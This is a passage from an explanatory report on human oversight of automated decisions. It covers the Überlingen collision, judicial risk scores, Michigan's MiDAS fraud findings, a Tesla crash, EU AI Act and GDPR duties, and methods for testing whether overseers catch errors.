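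Technicians were also working on the radar system that night, and their work had disabled the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting courses. The controller didn't know this, and his display didn't show it. The centre's direct telephone lines to its neighbours were out of service for most of the last 15 minutes, and the backup line had a fault.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
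| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets a conflict alert and tries in vain to phone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller orders the Tu-154 to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert goes to the Zurich workstation, and nobody notices it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tu-154 |
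| 13 | The 757 crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tu-154 to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tu-154's crew had already begun to descend when they received a TCAS advisory to climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the advisory. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised it again when a second advisory required a steeper climb, but the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed their own advisory to descend, so both aircraft were going down.

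The controller had a radio and full authority to use it, but he lacked time and information. The alert in Karlsruhe came 85 seconds before his first order. If he had received an alert at the same time, he could have separated the aircraft before TCAS gave any instructions. He also couldn't see the TCAS advisories, which reached controllers only if a pilot reported them by radio.

The Tu-154 crew's rules also conflicted. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The BFU found that international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. It assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come seven seconds before the advisory.

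The report names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tu-154's crew manoeuvred against the advisory. The systemic causes it names include the poor integration of TCAS into aviation and a management that had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. Bahrain, where the 757 was registered, argued in a statement published with the report that the report should have focused less on individuals and more on the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

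Three months after the crash, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, later wrote this priority into its procedures, with an exception for cases where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. In the European Union, the binding rule is SERA.11014, which should still be in force as of December 2026.

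There is a good case for following TCAS at that stage because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller was speaking to only one. But it matters just as much that both crews follow the same authority. The 757's crew followed TCAS and still died because the other crew followed the controller. Weighing conflicting orders on their merits would be sensible in many jobs, but a captain who does so can make the other aircraft's manoeuvre unsafe.

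In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The controller was killed in 2004, before the trial, by a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash and held him personally responsible.

### Judges and risk scores

Aviation could settle on a fixed priority because two crews had to act together within seconds. American courts instead treat automated risk scores as advice that a judge is free to reject. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, using data such as age and criminal history. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how judges use these scores. The review is not systematic, and most of its evidence comes from the United States.

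The evidence they collected doesn't suggest that judges rely too much on the scores. Judges often override them. Stevenson and Doleac, who studied a sentencing tool in Virginia, even found that its recommendations lost influence over time. Skitka's students and the doctors who followed faulty advice behaved differently. Judges have long experience of similar decisions and clear authority to depart from the score, which may explain part of the difference.

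The tools are also much weaker than the 95% system in the calculation above. One review of six tools used before trial found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for a measure called the area under the curve. A value of 0.7 means that the tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who reoffends a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who doesn't 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A judge who knows something relevant about the defendant could therefore have good reason to disagree with the tool.

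The evidence is less clear on whether judges improve outcomes when they disagree with a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial, which tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but this figure overstates the tool's influence because they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. Good and bad overrides may have cancelled each other out.

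A study by Angelova and colleagues compared the decisions of 62 judges with an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, and others made worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only some identified the useful part. The sample is small, so this explanation is tentative.

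Overrides can also introduce bias. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, while differences in age, employment and marital status were associated with more lenient sentences.

Courts also have trouble learning which overrides were mistakes. They can see the error when a judge releases someone against the score's advice and that person reoffends, but they can't find out what someone jailed against the tool's advice would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced it by using cases that a court had assigned at random to strict and lenient judges, so that the lenient judges' releases gave evidence about defendants whom stricter judges had jailed. They found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people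 with a 48% predicted risk. In a simulation, their algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailings by up to 41.9%. The simulation replaced the judges' decisions altogether, so judges who receive the same predictions as advice may not achieve these reductions.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Studies outside the courts have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

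The disagreement calculation shows how both can be true. The operator who prevailed in a random half of the disagreements got 87.5% of decisions right, more than the operator alone but less than the system alone.

The meta-analysis also found that combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice. The combination lost performance mainly in tasks that required a decision. Results were more favourable for creating content, but few of the experiments tested this.

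These averages don't justify removing overrides from a system as soon as it outperforms its users. Most experiments count every error equally and don't include failures such as a broken sensor or a weight entered in the wrong units. A person who does worse than the system on ordinary cases can still notice an unusual case that the system misses. The results do count against giving people a vague duty to second-guess everything, because people given that duty will probably replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

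### Fraud findings without a reviewer in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went to the opposite extreme with MiDAS, a fraud detection system. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency let MiDAS determine that people had obtained benefits by fraud, often with no human review. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as a difference between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply in time, or gave an answer that the software treated as an admission, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud.

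Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the online account where the agency had sent the questions. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. About 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings that had some employee involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how many errors the employees prevented. But a 44% error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, and it shows that having a person somewhere in the process was not enough to make the findings reliable.

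Claimants had a kind of override because they could appeal, but they lacked several of the conditions for using it. Those who never saw the notice had no time to respond, and those who saw it might not know which figures had caused the accusation. No employee had to approve the decision before it took effect, so the agency had shifted the work of finding its errors to the people they harmed.

Human review at that scale is affordable. If each of the 40,000 cases took 30 minutes, the review would take 20,000 hours, or about six full-time employees working 1,800 hours a year for the 22 months. For their review to be useful, those employees would have needed the original wage records, the authority to close a case, and a target that didn't reward them for confirming fraud.

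### An accelerator that overrode the car in Texas

A crash in Texas raises the opposite problem, because the driver's override worked. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and drove into a house. A 76-year-old woman inside died. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver fully responsible.

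According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that the driver "manually overrode" the system before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It had over five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit.

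*Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that the NTSB's findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. The findings also show that a driver can be in control while an automated system is on. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The NTSB's data are consistent with that, but they also show that his pedal input overrode the system.

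The preliminary findings don't establish who was responsible, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A pedal sensor records how far the pedal was pressed, but it can't show whether the driver pressed it deliberately, mistook it for another pedal or lost consciousness. The findings also don't state how much time passed between the pedal input and the impact, so they don't show how long the driver had to correct a mistake. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reported the criminal charge on 2 July, about two weeks before the NTSB published the pedal data. The victim's family had already sued Tesla and the driver.

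Designers have good reasons to let the accelerator prevail. A driver may need to speed up to get out of the way of a lorry, or to keep moving when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Many cars with automatic emergency braking let the driver cancel it by pressing the accelerator hard. But a designer can make the rule depend on the circumstances. Full acceleration is normal on an empty motorway slip road but much more likely to be an error on a 30 mph street that ends at a house, where the car could limit its power or brake while sounding a warning. If the car misclassified a deliberate input as an error, the driver would lose some acceleration, whereas acting on a mistaken input could kill someone.

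Tesla may be moving in this direction. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), an article on the Tesla news site Teslarati, reports that the Automatic Collision Evasion feature lets the driving software intervene even when the driver is in manual control. The article doesn't specify whether the feature would override a fully pressed accelerator. If it would, Tesla would also have to decide what happens when the software misreads the road.

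## What the law requires and how compliance is tested

Companies mostly decide for themselves how an override works, but legislators have begun to require one. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which gives separate duties to the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. As of December 2026, the duties on instructions, human oversight and logs do not yet apply.

### When the AI Act's oversight duties begin

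The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and sets two new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
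| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Hiring, credit scoring, public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system placed on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough, so a provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

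These duties will not apply to many of the systems discussed so far. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to the laws of their own sectors, and the Omnibus has moved machinery into the same group. Annex III doesn't list share trading, so the Act's oversight rules would not have covered Citigroup's order system. Even the software that checked the amoxicillin order may fall outside the Act. It may only compare an allergy entry with a fixed rule, whereas an AI system "infers" how to generate its outputs, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

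One related duty, in Article 4, does apply as of December 2026. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, and the article now states that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

### What the provider must supply

Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates each ward patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the software is a medical device that needs outside certification, it will count as high-risk from August 2028.

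*Article 13*, in the European Commission's official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, will require the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

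Article 13 doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to report. The hospital should ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a positive predictive value from the provider's trial may not hold on the hospital's wards.

The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists, in paragraph 4, five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

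| Point | The overseer can | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect faults | A nurse knows that the provider tested the model only on adults |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes patients whom the model wrongly rated "low risk" |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A nurse knows that "30" means a 30% chance of sepsis, not a grade of severity |
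| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A doctor starts antibiotics despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Staff switch the model off and return to scheduled checks |

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate.

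The provider must also build the system to record events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the records must help identify risks and support monitoring after the sale. For remote biometric identification, the article specifies minimum contents, such as the times of each use and who verified the results. For other systems, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, the Act doesn't specify which data to record. A provider could therefore argue that a log of scores and button presses is enough, even if it omits the warning the nurse saw.

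### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as the deployer, to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A patient might bring a claim much later, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months could destroy the best evidence of what its staff saw.

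The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report any serious incident immediately. If the hospital learns that the sepsis model misses most cases in patients on a common drug, it can't just warn the nurses and keep using the model while the provider works on an update.

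The hospital's duty to suspend the model is less clear if the scores are accurate but nurses dismiss nearly every warning. The hospital could argue that the model itself presents no risk. The authority could reply that the instructions rely on nurses to respond, so the hospital knows that a required safeguard has failed. The authority's argument fits the purpose of Article 14 better, but no court has yet decided the question.

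*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), warns that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they should intervene, whom they should contact next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Articles 14 and 26 together cover most of what an override needs, including information, authority and a safe state, but neither explicitly requires that the person overseeing the system have enough time. "Necessary support" could include time, and a regulator should probably read it that way, because even a trained nurse with a working stop button can't review 40 patients in five minutes.

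### Who is responsible for automation bias

The AI Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. For example, the instructions for a sepsis model may explain automation bias well, but a hospital may still use the model on a ward where one exhausted nurse watches 30 patients.

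They also see a risk that providers will treat the duty as just a requirement to print a notice. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think providers must take measures that work. They read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty to address the causes within their control, because staff can hardly have the "necessary" training and support if nobody has prepared them for a bias that is named in the Act.

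This reading would close much of the gap, but only if a court accepted it. The wording is also awkward because it concerns awareness of automation bias, and a person can be aware of the bias and still show it. In Skitka's experiments, explaining the bias reduced one type of error but not the other. A ward could also reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, for example by giving each nurse fewer patients.

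A provider that worries only about automation bias may also make operators distrust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it could comply by constantly warning that its own system may be wrong, which would encourage people to reject correct outputs. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences of those mistakes.

Another gap is that Article 6(3) lets providers decide for themselves that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. They can do so, for instance, if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway the person making it. However, an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

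### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies and should still be in force in December 2026. The law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that the article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

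Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of such a score asked for information about the logic behind it.

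SCHUFA calculated the score, but the bank refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that this would leave a gap in legal protection. The court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Michalsons reports that the German court then had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

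The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement between human decisions and scores can have more than one explanation. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, its loan officers may be following the score, or they may be finding the same unpaid debts themselves. The bank could test this by giving officers copies of past applications with only the score changed. If most decisions change with the score, the officers are relying on it heavily, even if they have full authority to disagree.

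Laux and Ruschemeier point out that complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a decision falls outside Article 22, because the court looked at how the whole lending process worked rather than at who had the formal power to decide.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. Neither text changes the law unless the EU adopts it.

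### Human involvement in the UK and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These came into force on 5 February 2026 and should remain in force as of December 2026. Under them, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there is such involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

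UK law now allows more solely automated decisions than EU law does, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation must tell people about significant decisions made this way, let them respond, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law doesn't set out what a reviewer has to do for human involvement to be "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations on this. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

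California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer's work to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
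- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The regulations, including the definition, took effect on 1 January 2026. A business that already uses such technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, must start giving notice, offering an opt-out and explaining its decisions by 1 January 2027.

Suppose a loan officer can reject a credit score but sees only the score and an "Approve" button. In California, her review wouldn't count as human involvement because she doesn't consider other relevant information. She would probably fail the UK test too, but showing this would require an argument about what "meaningful" requires. The Californian test is easier to check, though a reviewer could meet all three of its conditions and still miss most errors.

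Under the GDPR, the UK rules and the Californian regulations, a business can avoid some duties by showing that a person was sufficiently involved in a decision. That gives it a reason to exaggerate the person's role. The AI Act's oversight duties, by contrast, generally apply whether or not someone confirms each decision.

### Written warnings in *State v. Loomis*

A judge easily meets California's conditions on authority and access to other information, but may still not know how much weight to give a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. The sentencing judge received a report that included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and cited Loomis's high risk when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his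 right to due process, partly because he could not challenge a method that the company kept secret.

The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must identify other factors that independently support the sentence. The court also required every report containing COMPAS scores to warn the judge of these limits:

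- The company treats the method as a trade secret.
- The scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggested that it might disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers designed it for decisions after sentencing, such as those about supervision.

The ruling should still bind Wisconsin's lower courts as of December 2026. It does not bind courts in other states.

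A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* rightly objected that judges can't tell from the warnings how strong these criticisms are and aren't given the means to find out. Suppose a score implies a 60% chance that a defendant will be arrested again. The required warning would be the same whether the true figure for similar people in Wisconsin was 57%, in which case the judge could nearly ignore the missing validation, or 35%, in which case the score would be badly misleading.

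The warnings also lack clear guidance on how to respond. A judge who reads that a tool may overrate the risk of minority defendants might discount a Black defendant's score by a little, by a lot or not at all, and could claim in each case to have taken the warning seriously.

A more useful warning would give a local result that the judge could compare with the score, such as "Of 400 people in this state with this score, 140 (35%) were arrested again within two years". The state would have to collect the data and update it as the population changes, and a single figure could still hide differences between groups. The existing warnings still have some value because they give a defence lawyer grounds to challenge a score. The court's demand for independent reasons probably protects defendants more, because an appeal court can check those reasons. But a judge who has already seen the score can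 often find other reasons for the same sentence.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the system is fit for use.

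A benefits office might answer complaints about an inaccurate fraud model by promising that an employee reviews every case. If the employee has two minutes per case and no access to the wage records, the promise protects the office more than the claimants. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, found a similar pattern in five case studies, in which lawmakers who tried to protect a value simply by adding a person to an automated process, or removing one, often left that value less secure.

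Green proposes institutional review instead. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. If experiments showed that employees could not detect the fraud model's errors, the agency would have to change the process or give up the model.

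The best argument for also keeping individual oversight is that institutional review assesses a system in general, usually before it is in use. It can't catch an error in a single case once the system is running, such as a child's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. A person affected by a decision may also need someone to listen to an explanation that the form has no field for. In Michigan, fraud findings made without any employee involvement were wrong far more often than those with some, although the two groups of cases may have differed.

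Green's proposal lets an agency keep its reviewers but requires it to show that they can do the job. This requirement is worth adopting even where a public vote on every algorithm would be impractical. The AI Act requires some of what Green proposes. Under Article 27, which will apply from December 2027, public bodies and some private deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and describe their oversight measures. But they don't have to test those measures or obtain public approval.

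### Checklists and tests

Regulators and auditors therefore need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. With an empirical test, researchers observe whether overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad outputs.

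A checklist is cheap and can reveal that a control is missing, but a team can meet every item on it and still catch no errors. Testing can show that the team is effective, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another hospital or to the next version of the model. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where the checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since a deployer can always explain its choice afterwards.

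It would be reasonable to use a checklist for features that an auditor can see and a test for anything that depends on behaviour. The auditor can confirm in a minute that the sepsis model has an off switch. To find out whether the ward can cope without the model, the hospital has to run a drill in which it switches the model off without notice on an ordinary afternoon, has a supervisor watch the patients, and times how long the staff take to restart their scheduled checks.

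### Planted errors

Airports already test human oversight during normal work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners should press a button when they see it, and a message then reveals that the threat was fictitious. Another message appears if they miss it. The airport learns what share of planted threats its screeners detect, and the screeners practise spotting objects they might otherwise never see.

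A hospital could do the same with its ordering software by adding a fictitious patient whose weight is in the wrong units. The pharmacy would need a reliable way to stop the order so that the planted error doesn't reach a real patient. The hospital should also tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when it will run them.

How often errors appear affects how well overseers catch them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. A training session full of planted errors will therefore make overseers look better at catching errors than they are at work, where errors are rare.

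Rare tests produce little data about any one person. If a doctor catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. If the hospital plants one error in every 100 orders and a doctor handles 50 orders a day, she will need 400 working days to see 200 planted errors. Twenty doctors together will see that many in 20 days. The method is therefore much better for judging a ward's arrangements than for ranking its doctors. Using it to punish individuals could also teach them to override anything that looks slightly odd.

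Planted errors can test overseers only where everyone agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers its results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. But an employer might judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might disagree with both. An auditor could test whether overseers notice the 75% ratio, but not whether they judge its fairness correctly.

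### Why an override rate proves little

Some deployers report how often their staff override a system, as if a higher figure meant better oversight. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an override reverses the recommendation. Three reviewers could produce these results:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions left |
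|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 |
| Anna | 50 | 45 (90%) | 5 (0.5%) | 10 |
| Ben | 50 | 5 (10%) | 45 (4.7%) | 90 |
| Clara | 200 | 50 (100%) | 150 (15.8%) | 150 |

Anna and Ben both override 5% of recommendations, but Anna removes most of the errors while Ben nearly doubles them. Clara has the highest override rate and catches every wrong recommendation, yet she ends up with more wrong decisions than either of them. An auditor therefore needs both the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch) and the wrongful-override rate (the share of correct outputs that they reject).

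The auditor also has to know how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 10 units of harm and rejecting a correct one does 1, the total harm is 500 with no reviewer, 55 with Anna, 495 with Ben and 150 with Clara. Under these weights, Clara's review prevents much more harm than it causes, while Ben's makes almost no difference.

The deployer can measure the detection rate by planting errors. To estimate the wrongful-override rate, it can take a random sample of real overrides and have an independent expert decide each case without seeing what the system or the reviewer chose. The deployer can then use the sample to estimate the total number of wrongful overrides, and divide that by the number of correct outputs. Because experts sometimes disagree, two should judge at least part of the sample.

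### Time and what was on the screen

The time spent on each case is easy to record and can show when reviewers have too much work to review cases properly. If a report takes 90 seconds to read and the typical reviewer approves it after eight, most reviewers aren't reading it in full. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine such time stamps for signs of poor attention. They think a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, so a pattern across many cases is stronger evidence.

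Slow approval is weaker evidence than fast approval of how carefully someone reviewed a case, because a reviewer who keeps a report open for ten minutes may have spent the time on something else. A deployer can learn more by comparing review times with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers who spend two minutes on a case catch 80% of planted errors and those who spend 20 seconds catch 30%, the hospital has evidence for setting the workload, although the slower reviewers may also catch more because they are more experienced.

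None of these measurements can be interpreted without a record of what the reviewer saw. For each case, a useful log would contain:

- the system's output, its stated confidence and the software version
- the exact warning, including how much of it was visible without scrolling
- when the warning appeared and when the reviewer responded
- what the reviewer did, the reason given and the final outcome
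- the warning settings in force and how many other warnings appeared in the same hour

At Citigroup, a log entry reading "711 warnings displayed, all overridden" would have been misleading, because the window showed only 18 messages at a time. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly require most of these details, so a hospital or bank that wants them should put them in its contract with the provider before buying the system. It can then test the log by reconstructing one past case and asking a colleague who wasn't involved to describe what the reviewer could have known.

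## How an ignored warning makes the operator liable

A log of what the doctor saw can also become evidence against her. In the version of the amoxicillin example in which the allergy is real, she clicks past the warning and the patient nearly dies. If the patient sues her for negligence in England or the United States, the ignored warning doesn't decide the case by itself. The court works through four steps:

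1. The doctor knew about the danger, or a reasonable doctor in her position would have known.
2. She breached her duty of care by going ahead, because a reasonable doctor would have stopped or checked.
3. The breach caused the injury, meaning that the patient would have escaped it if she had taken proper care.
4. If other people or companies were also at fault, the court divides the loss among them.

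Lawyers usually treat the first step as part of the second, but separating them makes it easier to see what a warning proves. The rules come mainly from court decisions and should still apply in England and, with variations, in the American states as of December 2026.

The warning helps the patient's lawyer most at the first step. The doctor can't defend herself by proving that she dismissed it without reading it, because the test includes what she should have known. At the second step, English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a 1997 House of Lords decision, courts can reject a common medical practice that has no logical basis. Evidence that her colleagues also click past allergy warnings therefore helps her but doesn't guarantee that she wins.

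At the third step, ignoring the warning may make no difference. Suppose the patient was confused by fever and would have denied having any allergy. If a careful doctor would have asked, believed the answer and prescribed amoxicillin anyway, carelessly dismissing the warning didn't cause the injury.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the doctor dismisses a warning without reading it. The warning is in the middle of the screen and reads "Stopped breathing after amoxicillin, March 2024". She has plenty of time, most such warnings are correct, and hospital policy requires her to ask the patient. She would probably lose at each of the first three steps.

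If the software had listed the allergy last among 40 warnings, in a window that showed 12 at a time, the first step would be weaker, because the court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have scrolled that far. The patient's lawyer would find it harder to prove that she should have known about the allergy if the other 39 warnings were trivial and the window had an "accept all" button. Proving this would be easier if the hospital had trained her to look for allergies at the bottom of the list.

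Suppose instead that the warning is prominent and she reads it, but the patient is in septic shock and may die within the hour. She knew about the danger, but the second step is now in doubt, because a reasonable doctor might also have given amoxicillin if a safer antibiotic would have taken 40 minutes to arrive. If the safer drug was in the same cupboard, the emergency would hardly excuse her choice.

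A known false-alarm rate also affects the second step. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose 10% of the ward's penicillin warnings concern a true allergy, and 5% of patients with a true allergy would have a life-threatening reaction, which is one such reaction for every 200 warnings. At one minute per patient, doctors would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes asking about allergies to find one patient in that danger, and most courts would probably expect them to ask. If only one warning in 1,000 were correct, they would spend about 333 hours, and a doctor who didn't ask would be easier to defend.

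The 10% average helps the doctor only if this warning resembled the others. A note that the patient stopped breathing two years ago isn't a probable false alarm just because the average is low. Alert fatigue may explain why she missed the note, but it is not a defence in itself, because English courts compare her with a reasonable doctor. Her fatigue matters more when the court decides how much of the blame belongs to the hospital.

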